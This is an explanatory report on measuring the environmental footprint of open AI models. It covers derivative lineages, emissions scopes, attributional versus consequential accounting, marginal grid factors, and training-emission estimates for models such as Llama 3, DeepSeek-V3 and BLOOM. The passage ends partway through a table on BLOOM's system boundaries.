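# Accounting for the Environmental Footprint of Open AI Models

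## What an open model is and where its footprint arises

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training runs a great deal of text through the model and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. An open model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Some developers also publish their training data and code, and others attach a licence that restricts what users may do, but the weights alone are enough for people to run the model and pass it on. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

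Making and running an AI model, open or closed, takes electricity. Generating that electricity usually emits greenhouse gases, cooling the computers often takes water, and manufacturing them takes energy and metals. These effects make up the model's environmental footprint. An open model's footprint is unusually hard to add up because, after its release, thousands of people copy, alter and run it on their own computers.

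Meta's Llama 3 is a good example because Meta disclosed both the computing time and the emissions of its training. The company released it in April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and newer models have since overtaken it.

### Base models and derivatives

Developers call a model trained from scratch a base model. A derivative is any model made from a base model, and developers can make one in several ways.

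Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or legal contracts. Training an adapter does something similar but takes less computing, because the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small extra set that works alongside them. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026), which calls for footprint reports on open models and everything made from them, points to an adapter method that can handle a model of 65 billion weights on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, which puts the work within reach of a hobbyist. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, usually with no further training. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits, so the model needs less memory (about a quarter as much when 8 bits replace 32) and often runs faster. In distillation,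 a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and so has to run the teacher as well as train the student.

Many derivatives end up on Hugging Face, a website that hosted 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how they were related. An uploader can describe a model on a page called a model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, one field of the card can name the parent model, and the site then labels the relation as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. These labels are the closest thing to a public record of which model came from which. The record is incomplete because distillation has no label of its own, and a derivative does not appear if its maker leaves the field empty or never uploads the model.

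Lineages can also span several generations. Laufer and colleagues counted five in the family of IBM's granite-3.1. The base model's direct children were thirteen quantized versions and five fine-tunes, and two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Four different people may have worked on a model in the last generation since IBM released the base model, each using some electricity.

### Who pays for the electricity and who can see it

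Meta paid for the training of Llama 3 and could measure the computing used on its own systems. Raza and colleagues, citing Meta's figures, report that training the two sizes took 7.7 million GPU-hours in total and caused about 2,290 tCO2e of emissions. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing, running for one hour. A tCO2e is a tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas that warms the planet as much.

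Suppose a small firm fine-tunes the 8-billion version to answer its customers' questions. The firm pays for the electricity, either directly or in the price of rented processors, and it can count the GPU-hours it uses. Raza and colleagues assume that a derivative takes between 1 GPU-hour, for an adapter, and 500, for a full fine-tune. Even 500 GPU-hours is only about one part in 15,000 of what Meta used. Outsiders rarely learn the real number. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to state emissions on the model card but doesn't require it.

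Next, a volunteer outside the firm quantizes its model. The conversion takes little computing, and its main effect is to change where people can run the model. Hugging Face recommends that developers publish quantized versions, for example in the GGUF file format, for users with limited computing power. Conversion therefore moves some of the use from data centres, which have meters, to laptops, which mostly do not.

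Other companies host the model, running it on servers to answer customers' requests over the internet. A host with its own servers pays the utility and can meter the machines. A host that rents servers pays the cloud company, which pays the utility. This host sees only an estimate of its share, based on the cloud company's rules. *Updated Carbon Methodology for the Amazon Web Services Customer Carbon Footprint Tool* explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now spreads the emissions of its idle servers over all its customers, so a customer's figure can change even if its usage does not. Meta does not routinely receive any of these figures.

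Finally, someone downloads the converted file and runs it at home. The electricity this uses is included in the household bill but not listed separately. The website can count the download, but the count does not show whether the person used the model every day for a year or deleted it after ten minutes.

With a closed service, one company can see all of this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and serves it centrally, so it can meter the electricity in the data centres that handle every request. It has reported more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day and is in a position to know how much electricity it takes to answer them. The public mostly lacks this information. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that disclosure has become rarer as models have grown. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), an estimate of training emissions across Hugging Face, leaves out closed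 models because their developers do not disclose training energy. There are exceptions, such as Google's published median of 0.24 watt-hours for a text request to its Gemini app.

OpenAI could fill most of the gap in public data about its models by publishing what it already measures. No one has the equivalent data for Llama 3, because its use is dispersed among the many people and organizations that run it. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Amazon, concludes that the total use of an open model may never be precisely measurable. Any figure for it will be an estimate based on samples and assumptions.

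### From computing time to emissions

The arithmetic that turns computing into emissions is short. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of the field, give it in two steps:

Energy (kWh) = power (kW) × time (h) × PUE

Emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computers' use. Carbon intensity is the emissions from generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity.

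A processor that draws 400 watts for 4 hours uses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 kWh. At a PUE of 1.1, the data centre uses 1.76 kWh in total. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, the job causes 0.70 kg of emissions. The same job would cause about 0.04 kg on the French grid, which runs largely on nuclear power and emitted about 0.022 kg per kWh in 2024.

The power term needs the most care. A chip's rated power is a maximum, and when Raza and colleagues have no measurement, they assume that processors draw 60 to 80 percent of it. The equipment around the chip also uses electricity. For their *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) metered part of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Their totals work out at 0.90 kWh per hour of use for an H100, a processor rated at 0.7 kW. The difference went to the rest of the servers, storage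 and cooling (the PUE was 1.21).

The formula covers only the electricity for running the machines. Embodied emissions come from making, moving and disposing of the hardware and buildings, and accountants spread them over the equipment's working life. At Jean Zay, embodied emissions and a small amount from leaking refrigerant and backup diesel together made up 46 percent of the yearly footprint. That share is high because French electricity is low-carbon. If the same machines ran on a grid emitting 0.4 kg per kWh, the share would drop to about 5 percent, although the embodied emissions would stay the same.

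Water is accounted for separately because a litre matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. The total also depends on whether the boundary includes power generation. Jean Zay evaporates 0.07 litres on site per kilowatt-hour, while French power generation consumes about 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour. Léobet and colleagues report both rates but leave the power stations' water out of their total for the model. Water that a site takes in and later returns counts as withdrawal but not as consumption. Jean Zay withdraws 3,000 cubic metres a year and consumes half of it.

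### Location-based and market-based figures, and the three scopes

Two companies can use the same electricity and report different emissions under the GHG Protocol, whose standards are among the most widely used for company emissions reports. Its Scope 2 guidance requires a location-based figure, which applies the average emission intensity of the local grid. Companies with the contracts to support it must also report a market-based figure, which reflects the electricity they chose to buy. A company that buys certificates from wind farms can therefore report low market-based emissions in a region that burns coal for electricity.

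Meta's figures for Llama 4, released in 2025, show how far apart location-based and market-based emissions can be. The model card, which Microsoft reproduces on its catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists location-based emissions of 1,354 and 645 tonnes for the two versions and market-based emissions of zero for both. Meta explains, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, that it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. The location-based figure is the better guide to the emissions from the grid electricity used in training. Kilowatt-hours are better still for comparing the efficiency of two models, because they don't depend on the grid's emissions or the company's energy contracts.

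There is disagreement over how much credit such purchases deserve. The GHG Protocol has proposed that large companies match their clean-energy contracts to their consumption hour by hour, and buy from sources that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. The *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports that both ideas drew low support and that the protocol's standards board asked in July 2026 for further work on several alternatives. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) puts publication of the new standard in 2027. Until then, a company can report zero market-based emissions using certificates for power generated in another season or on a distant grid.

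The GHG Protocol also sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, such as from its own gas turbines or backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, including those from manufacturing its servers.

The electricity used to run an open model falls under different emissions scopes depending on who reports it. If a bank runs Llama 3 on its own servers, it reports the emissions from that electricity under scope 2. If it pays a host to run the model instead, the emissions move to its scope 3, where *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed method for companies, places most purchased AI services. The host or its cloud supplier reports the same emissions under its own scope 2. This overlap is deliberate,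 since each company is supposed to see the emissions it can influence, but it means that adding up company reports doesn't give a model's total. The reports also omit people who run the model at home, since they don't file any.

### Life-cycle assessment

Company reports cover organisations, so analysts assess products with life-cycle assessment, a method defined by the international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. It counts a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The analyst sets the goal and scope, makes an inventory of all inputs and outputs, converts the inventory into effects such as warming, and interprets the result. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) applies these four stages to machine learning.

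To set the scope of an assessment, the analyst chooses a system boundary and a functional unit. The system boundary is the list of activities that the assessment includes. The functional unit is the amount of service to which the analyst assigns the footprint. *Towards Green AI* (Clemm and Wimalawarne, 2024) gives the example of a car, where the usual unit is one kilometre driven and each kilometre carries a share of the factory's emissions as well as those from the fuel. Possible units for a language model include a request and a token, which is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads or writes. Bashir and colleagues object to requests because a one-token label and a 4,000-token conversation both count as one. Counting tokens reflects that difference, but a model that produces images or sound may have no tokens to count.

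Léobet and colleagues set a careful boundary for their assessment of Lucie 7B, a French-led open model with 7 billion weights. They included data preparation, training and validation, the servers, storage, power supply and cooling, and the manufacture of all that equipment. The total was 21.1 tCO2e for 574,564 GPU-hours. They left out the building, which is more than 50 years old, and the staff. They also left out all use of the model after release, partly because they had no data on it yet and partly because unknown third parties can reuse and modify any open model, and no single assessment can track them.

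A full account of Llama 3 therefore needs to estimate the footprint of training the base model, making all the derivatives, and everyone's use of both. Meta published a figure for the main training runs. There are only estimates for derivatives and use. The derivatives can be at least partly counted, but much of the use is unobserved.

Even a perfect total would leave two questions open. The first is how to divide it among Meta, the firm that fine-tuned the model, the host and the person asking the question. Attributional accounting addresses this by dividing up emissions that have already happened. The second is what the release changed, which consequential accounting addresses by comparing the world with the release to a world without it. On the second question, Meta states in the Llama 4 card that because it releases the models openly, others will not incur the training energy and emissions.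 That holds for a company that would otherwise have trained a similar model, but not for the many users who would never have trained one and whose fine-tuning and daily use may exist only because the weights were free to download.

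## Choosing between attributional and consequential accounting

Meta's figure of 2,290 tCO2e for training Llama 3 is attributional because it assigns to the model the emissions associated with the electricity its training used. A consequential account would estimate how much the project changed world emissions. That change could differ from 2,290 tonnes because Meta might have used the same processors for other work, and because the power stations that would have cut their output without the project are not a representative sample of the grid.

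*Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) traces the distinction to the early 1990s, when practitioners disagreed about which data to use in life-cycle assessments. The current names date from a 2001 workshop.

*Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burrit and Christ, 2019) quotes the formal definitions that the United Nations Environment Programme and SETAC, a scientific society, published in 2011. An attributional analyst links activities to a product "according to a normative rule", while a consequential analyst includes activities to the extent that they are expected to change when demand for the product changes. An attributional share is therefore correct only relative to the chosen rule, such as dividing emissions in proportion to GPU-hours, and a different rule gives a different, equally correct share. A consequential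 estimate concerns a real quantity, the change in emissions that a decision causes, but nobody can observe it because the world without the decision never happens.

### How the calculations differ

Suppose the small firm with the fine-tuned Llama 3 rents space on a server shared with three other customers. Attributional and consequential accounts can start from the same meter readings, but they differ in what they include.

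An attributional account covers the activities that contracts and physical flows connect to the firm: running the server and the building, generating the electricity and manufacturing the chips. A consequential account covers whatever the firm's decision changes. It leaves out manufacturing the server if the host would have bought it anyway. It includes activities the firm has no dealings with, such as a rival's job that moves to another data centre because the one the firm uses is full.

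The choice also determines how to count shared equipment. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) proposes a sharing rule for AI services. The rule assigns each program the extra electricity it draws, an equal share of the electricity the machine uses just by being switched on, and a share of the impact of manufacture and disposal, for instance in proportion to its running time. Say the server draws 400 watts when idle and the firm's program adds 150. With four programs running, the firm's attributional share is 150 + 400/4 = 250 watts. The consequential figure is 150 watts if the host would have kept the server on for the other three customers, and 550 watts if the firm's arrival makes the host switch on another server.

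Emissions are harder to account for when a data centre has a by-product, such as waste heat sold to a district heating network, because one supply of electricity then makes two products. An attributional analyst splits the emissions between computing and heat using a property they share. Ekvall points out that price is the only such property for a steel mill that sells residual heat, and the same is plausibly true of a data centre. Computing would then get nearly all of the emissions because it earns nearly all of the money. A consequential analyst assigns all of the data centre's emissions to computing, then subtracts what the heating network's boilers no longer emit. This method, called substitution or system expansion, can produce a negative total if the boilers were dirty enough.

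The subtraction depends on an assumption about how the town would otherwise have heated its homes. Every consequential estimate needs a counterfactual like this, whereas an attributional account of last year's computing needs only records of what happened and the sharing rule.

Attributional shares have one further advantage, which is that they can add up to a total. Brander and colleagues show with a small invented market why consequential results do not. Four suppliers make the same product and enter production in a fixed order, as demand rises:

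| Supplier | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg CO2e) | Total (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 45 | 7 on average | 315 |

Suppliers A, B and C are already at full capacity, so one more order means one more unit from D and 10 kg more emissions. This holds for each of the 45 buyers considered alone, but adding up 10 kg for each gives 450 kg, while the market emits only 315 kg. Assigning each buyer the average of 7 kg gives the right total but understates how much any one buyer could reduce emissions by ordering less.

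The example also applies to clean-energy purchases. A customer who insists on buying from A, the cleanest supplier, does not reduce total emissions, because A cannot make any more and another customer ends up with D's output. Similarly, a certificate from a wind farm that already sells all it can generate changes which customer reports low emissions, but not the total emitted. A contract that gets a new wind farm built is different because it adds clean supply.

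Consequential estimates can be added together in a more limited sense. If a firm estimates the effect of fine-tuning a model, and then the effect of hosting it once it has been fine-tuned, the sum is the effect of doing both. Adding estimates is a mistake only when someone does it for every product in the economy and expects the total to equal the world's emissions.

Even for attributional accounts, it is contested whether all products' results should add up to the world total, and *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* lists this among the open points. In practice, the results can easily fail to add up when companies follow different rules. For example, suppose a grid generates half its power from wind and half from coal, and the coal power emits 1 kg per kWh. If one company buys certificates for all the wind power and reports zero emissions, while everyone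 else reports the grid average of 0.5 kg per kWh, the reports cover only half of the coal emissions. To cover all of them, the other customers must use the average for the remaining power, which is 1 kg per kWh.

### Average and marginal electricity

Most of the difference in an AI footprint comes from the choice of grid emission factor. The average factor is the carbon intensity of the grid as a whole, while the marginal factor is the emissions caused by one more kilowatt-hour of demand.

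Analysts who use average data for electricity must still choose which average. Ekvall notes that when a buyer has a contract with a known supplier, attributional practice is to use that supplier's average, or the average of the wind farms named in the contract. When the supplier is unknown, many guidelines recommend the national average. But power crosses borders, so an analyst could equally use the average for the Nordic market or all of northern Europe, or, where transmission lines are congested, for a zone within one country. The analyst must also decide whether to average the power an area generates or the power it uses, which includes imports.

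Marginal factors need more judgement because extra demand affects how much existing plants generate in the short run and which plants companies build and close in the long run. Wind farms and most nuclear plants already run whenever they can, so the extra short-run output usually comes from a fuel-burning plant with spare capacity. Some writers call the short-run effect the operating margin and the long-run effect the built margin, although Ekvall finds "built" misleading because the effect may be to keep an old coal plant open.

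Ekvall argues that even a single user has an expected long-run effect, using the lighting in one house as an example. The chance that the lighting will tip an investor's decision toward building a power plant is tiny, but if it does, the effect is far larger than the lighting's own consumption. Multiplying the small chance by the large effect gives an expected change in production capacity of one kilowatt-hour a year for each kilowatt-hour a year of use. The same reasoning applies to someone who runs Llama 3 on a laptop.

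Short-run effects are changes in how hard existing power plants run, and long-run effects are changes in which plants open or close, regardless of when either happens. A data centre's demand in 2026 may have a long-run effect by influencing which plants open or close in the 2030s. How hard existing plants run in 2050 to meet demand in 2050 is a short-run effect, although it comes later.

Ekvall considers long-run effects typically more important, since decisions to build or close a power plant affect emissions for years. But extra electricity use may have little influence on what gets built if a region has more capacity than it needs, or if governments are adding wind and solar power to meet political targets regardless of demand.

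A marginal factor also applies only to small changes in demand. Over a narrow range, emissions rise almost linearly with demand, and the factor is the slope of that line. A fleet of new AI data centres can push a regional grid well outside that range. The analyst then needs what Ekvall calls incremental data, which describe how the whole system would respond to a change of that size.

In theory, the best way to estimate the effect of extra electricity demand is to run a model of the power system with and without it and compare the results. But these estimates are unstable. For example, in models of Swedish electricity use, the marginal effect varied greatly with assumptions about investment costs, future fuel prices and policy. For analysts without such a model, Ekvall suggests starting with new gas-fired plants as the long-run margin, then testing the result with old coal and old nuclear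 plants, which lie near opposite ends of the range for several environmental effects.

### The same inference on two grids

Suppose a company hosts Llama 3 and uses 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, including cooling. It is considering moving this work from a hypothetical grid that averages 0.4 kg per kWh to the French grid, which averages 0.022 kg. The marginal plants below are also hypothetical.

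Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat. A modern gas plant turns roughly 55 percent of that heat into electricity, so it emits about 0.36 kg per kWh of electricity. An older coal plant emits about 0.9 kg. The table counts only emissions from the power stations themselves, so new wind power counts as zero.

| Assumption | Staying put (t CO2 a year) | Moving to France (t CO2 a year) | Effect of the move |
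|---|---|---|---|
| Average factors | 400 | 22 | −378 |
| Short run: gas plants respond in both cases | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Short run: gas responds now, coal after the move | 360 | 900 | +540 |
| Long run: the move lets a coal plant close, and France adds wind | 900 | 0 | −900 |

Attributional accounting gives a saving of 378 tonnes, which the company would be allowed to report in its location-based inventory. Consequential accounting gives a range from a saving of 900 tonnes to an increase of 540. France can have a very low average emission factor and a much higher marginal one because it trades electricity with its neighbours. When a data centre in France uses power that would otherwise have been exported, a gas or coal plant in another country may have to make up the difference. When French plants have low-carbon power that they cannot sell, the marginal factor drops close to zero, and a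 job that the host can delay until then adds very little to emissions.

Given this range, the company has weak grounds for telling customers that moving will cut world emissions by 378 tonnes. Using less electricity is the more reliable option. If the company stays where it is and serves the same requests with half the electricity, perhaps by using a quantized model, emissions fall in every row, by between 180 and 450 tonnes.

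Average emission factors can hide the benefit of using less electricity once the work is in France. Halving electricity use there saves 11 tonnes at the French average, which hardly seems worth the engineering effort, but 180 tonnes if a gas plant reduces its output in response. Ekvall gives the same warning about Norway and Sweden, where an attributional study can conclude that efficient household appliances are unimportant because so little of the national grid's electricity comes from fossil fuel.

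### Which decisions each method serves

Company inventories are attributional because companies use them to track progress towards targets, some of which come from a global carbon budget. Brander and colleagues cite a range of 550 to 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050 for limiting warming to 2°C. Such a budget can be split between sectors and companies only if the parts add up to the whole.

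Product labels are attributional too, although the case for this is less clear. *Relevance of attributional and consequential information for environmental product labelling* (Weidema, Simas and colleagues, 2020) reports general agreement in the literature that labels should use consequential modelling, but finds that every existing labelling scheme uses attributional modelling. It also examines a dual label that would show both results. The argument for consequential labels is that labels exist to influence purchases, so they should describe the effects of those purchases. But two assessors of the same product also need to reach about the same number, and attributional rules make that easier. Ekvall notes that environmental product declarations, a formal kind of label, have detailed guidelines that specify the method.

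A customer choosing a host wants to know what the choice will change, as in the French example. An attributional comparison is still useful for checking how efficiently each host runs its machines, if it compares kilowatt-hours per token on the same model and workload.

The decision to release a model's weights also needs a consequential estimate. This estimate is harder than anything in the grid example because it depends on what other developers and thousands of users would have done without the release.

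Governments have to use both approaches. A law that makes data centres report their electricity use needs an attributional rule that an inspector can check, while a subsidy for moving computing to low-carbon regions needs a consequential estimate of whether emissions would fall. The choice between the approaches came up early in European biofuel policy. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008), a guide for policy makers, notes that the European Union expected to tie incentives to a fuel's emissions savings relative to fossil fuel. It warns that people who do not separate the two approaches may pick the wrong one, mix them in one assessment or misread the results.

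### The dispute over method

The argument over which method to prefer began with Bo Weidema, who wrote in 1993 that published guidance on life-cycle assessment neglected the role of markets. He wanted inventories to reflect the consequences of acting on a study's results. Brander and colleagues trace the debate from there. Wenzel took the strongest position in 1998, arguing that the only purpose of an assessment is to inform decisions, so only the consequential method is appropriate. Tillman replied in 2000 that attributional studies can also help people find improvements, and that the systems a decision will change are hard to identify.

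Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig published the best-known critique of attributional accounting in 2014, *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers*. They argued that attributional studies don't try to measure the total change a decision causes, and that nobody can choose rationally between policies without that information. They accepted attributional accounts for some purposes, such as allocating responsibility for harm.

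Suh and Yang, and separately Dale and Kim, replied that the economic models behind consequential studies may not correctly predict how a system will change. Brandão and colleagues defended attributional studies for labels and for checking compliance with regulations. Plevin and colleagues answered that uncertainty about consequences is itself useful information. If one option does well under every plausible scenario and another does not, a policy maker should prefer the first. In the grid example, using less electricity did well under every plausible scenario, and moving to France did not.

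Ekvall accepts that consequential assessment is more accurate in principle but takes the objection further than the 2014 critics did. As an analyst refines an attributional study, the result converges on one figure, but adding a causal link to a consequential study can turn a saving into an increase, and the next link may reverse the result again. A consequential study with very uncertain results may therefore lead decision makers to the right choice no more often than an attributional one. The uncertainty also helps anyone who wants to delay an environmental measure, since they can always find a scenario in which it fails. Ekvall recommends presenting the results as the consequences that were foreseeable within the chosen method, not as the actual consequences.

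This is a serious problem for consequential accounting, but it doesn't make attributional results a good guide to action. The 378-tonne figure in the French example is stable because the calculation ignores how power stations respond. Despite its precision, it can mislead because it measures the wrong quantity.

The later debate has been about responsibility. Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2018), in *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, observe that published studies rarely specify and justify their modelling choices. In their view, responsibility only makes sense for things a person can change, so a responsible company must account for the consequences of its decisions and may choose to take responsibility for other activities in its supply chain.

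Brander and colleagues disagree, partly because consequential results do not add up to total emissions. They also argue that a company could take a vast number of decisions, including decisions to stop other people's emissions, and a purely consequential standard would hold it responsible for every one it passed up. An attributional boundary gives it a manageable place to begin. They propose using both methods for different purposes. For Meta, this could mean using an attributional inventory to set targets and making a consequential estimate before each major release. Weidema and colleagues maintained in a 2019 response that consequential methods were enough, and a further letter, *Attributional and consequential methods are both necessary for managing responsibility*, disputed the assumptions behind that claim.

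The argument has not changed common practice much. Paulillo's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Attributional life cycle assessment*, calls the attributional approach arguably the most widely used.

### What studies of AI use

In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) assess Moshi, an open speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and, unusually, state that their approach is attributional. They count the electricity and hardware used in the model's research, development and training, but exclude changes in other industries that result from using AI and wider changes in how people live. Other AI assessments often take attributional steps without using the word. Clemm and Wimalawarne, for example, treat AI servers and networks as shared infrastructure and assign a service only its proportional share of the footprint.

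Developers have practical reasons to use attributional accounting. Kyutai could supply logs of its own training runs, but it could not record what other laboratories would have done without Moshi.

Ligozat and colleagues come closer to a consequential method. To judge whether an AI service helps the environment, they compare an application that uses AI, such as a building with smart thermostats, with the same application without it. They also want the comparison to include changes in people's behavior. But their rule for sharing a server's footprint is attributional, so their method mixes the two approaches. In the server example above, that rule would assign 250 watts to the AI service, although switching the service off might save only 150 watts, or as much as 550 if the host could then shut down a whole machine.

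## Measuring the training of the base model

Training is the part of an open model's footprint that one organisation can measure in full, because the developer runs or rents all the machines. The quality of an outside estimate depends on what the developer recorded and published. The best record is metered electricity use. Without it, analysts multiply GPU-hours by an assumed power draw. If the GPU-hours are missing too, they estimate them by working out how much arithmetic the training took and dividing by the speed of the hardware. If they know only the number of weights, they use a statistical formula that relates that number to emissions.

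### Metered electricity

A developer can read power directly from the processors. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They logged the power of one server more than once a second and scaled up to all the servers in the run. While the 7-billion-weight model trained, each H100 processor drew over 600 watts on average, more than 85 percent of its rated 700. Whenever the run paused to save a copy of the weights, the draw fell to just over 100 watts.

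These sensors miss the rest of the server, including its memory, fans and network cards, so the 2025 results are a lower bound. For the newer Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies the processors' power by 1.74 to cover the other equipment, then by a PUE of 1.2. The 1.74 is an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, not a measurement of the cluster.

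By this method, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour. Meter readings from the Jean Zay supercomputer, where Léobet and colleagues assessed Lucie 7B, work out to 0.90 kWh per GPU-hour for the same type of processor, with everything included. Part of the gap may arise because the Jean Zay figure averages over many users' jobs, some of which leave processors idle.

### GPU-hours multiplied by power

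Most published figures come from a simpler calculation. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, multiplies GPU-hours by the power of one GPU and by PUE. For Llama 1, 2 and 3, Meta assumed that each GPU drew its full rated power throughout training.

For Llama 3, 7.7 million GPU-hours at 700 watts come to 5.4 GWh. Dividing Meta's 2,290 tCO2e by that gives 0.42 kg per kWh. If Meta also included a PUE of 1.1, the electricity rises to 5.9 GWh and the implied carbon intensity drops to 0.39 kg per kWh, almost exactly the US average that Meta used for the first Llama. The match may be a coincidence, because Morrison and colleagues report that Meta used a regional factor for Llama 3. If Meta had published the kilowatt-hours, readers could calculate the carbon intensity without assuming a PUE.

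Meta's method overstates the power of the processors but leaves out the rest of the servers, which is probably the larger error. Training Llama 3 would have taken 6.9 GWh at Jean Zay's 0.90 kWh per GPU-hour, or 10.4 GWh at Olmo 3's 1.35 kWh. With a carbon intensity of 0.39 kg per kWh, that is about 2,700 or 4,000 tonnes. Meta's servers may be more efficient than either comparison, but a figure based on maximum processor power can still be too low.

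DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, came with 2.79 million GPU-hours but no measured power. Raza and colleagues assumed that each H800 processor drew half of its rated 700 watts, and they used a PUE of 1.1 and China's average carbon intensity:

2.79 million h × 0.35 kW × 1.1 = 1.07 GWh

1.07 GWh × 0.51 kg per kWh = 548 tCO2e

They then varied the assumptions:

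| Case | Share of rated power | PUE | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Result (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 1.1 | 0.35 | 301 |
| Middle | 50% | 1.1 | 0.51 | 548 |
| High | 70% | 1.2 | 0.60 | 984 |

Raza and colleagues call carbon intensity the largest source of uncertainty in such estimates. For DeepSeek-V3, power matters just as much. Going from the low to the high case multiplies the result by 1.75 for power and by 1.71 for carbon intensity.

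The true figure could also lie outside this range. Training in a region with plenty of hydropower would have emitted well under 301 tonnes. Emissions could also be higher, because all three cases leave out the rest of the server, and even the high case is based on only 0.59 kWh per GPU-hour. At Jean Zay's 0.90 kWh, the training would have used 2.5 GWh and emitted about 1,280 tonnes on China's average grid. The assumption of half power is weak too. Raza and colleagues base it on the model's design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. That design reduces the arithmetic per token but doesn't necessarily leave the processors idle.

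### Estimates from arithmetic and from size

When a developer gives no GPU-hours, analysts can estimate them from the number of operations. *Hugging Carbon* uses a standard approximation for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 GPU can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, training would take about 1.8 million GPU-hours.

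Training runs are much slower than the hardware's peak speed because processors spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) compared theoretical and reported training times for models that disclosed both, and found that a typical run reaches about 27 percent of peak speed. For Llama 3 70B, that ratio gives 6.6 million GPU-hours, close to the model's share of Meta's total, which is about 6.4 million if hours were proportional to emissions. *Hugging Carbon* assumes 45 percent for the H100, which gives 3.9 million.

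The close match at 27 percent is partly luck. The same ratio gives 0.75 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter version, but the real number was about 1.3 million. An average efficiency is more suitable for surveying many models than for estimating the footprint of a single one.

*Hugging Carbon* also fits two regressions, which are formulas that estimate emissions from other quantities, based on a set of known cases. The first uses the number of operations, the type of processor and the grid's carbon intensity. The second, for models whose developers disclose almost nothing, replaces the number of operations with the number of weights, and the processor type with a label for fine-tuned models. The table applies each method to Llama 3 70B, with a carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kWh in both regressions.

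| Method | Estimate for Llama 3 70B (tCO2e) |
|---|---|
| Meta's own figure, from GPU-hours and rated power | 1,900 |
| *Hugging Carbon*'s published estimate | 1,010 |
| Regression on operations | about 630 |
| Regression on number of weights | about 44 |

The last estimate is too low by a factor of more than 40. The amount of text used in training cannot be inferred from the number of weights, and Meta used far more text for Llama 3 than for its predecessors. Meta reports 31 tonnes of CO2e for Llama 2 7B and about 390 tonnes for Llama 3 8B, although the two models are nearly the same size.

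*Hugging Carbon* tested its method by hiding known data and then estimating it, and 90 percent of the size-only estimates fell within about a factor of two of the known values. Both results can be true, because most models in the collection are small and long training runs like Llama 3's are exceptions. But a few such runs produce most of the total emissions.

*Hugging Carbon* also compared its estimates with the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. Excluding the most extreme cases, 74 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figures, and the median error was 32 percent. The comparison mainly tests agreement with developers' own calculations rather than with metered electricity use. Only 15 of the 5,227 popular models in the collection disclose their electricity use.

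### How the system boundary changes BLOOM's total

BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion weights that the BigScience research collaboration trained at Jean Zay in 2022. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, calculated its emissions for several system boundaries:

| What the account includes | tCO2e |
|---|---|
| Electricity the processors used in the final training run ("dynamic" power) | 24.7 |
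| The above, plus idle power and infrastructure | 39.3 |
| The above, plus making the hardware | 50.5 |
| The whole project, with intermediate models and evaluation | 123.8 |

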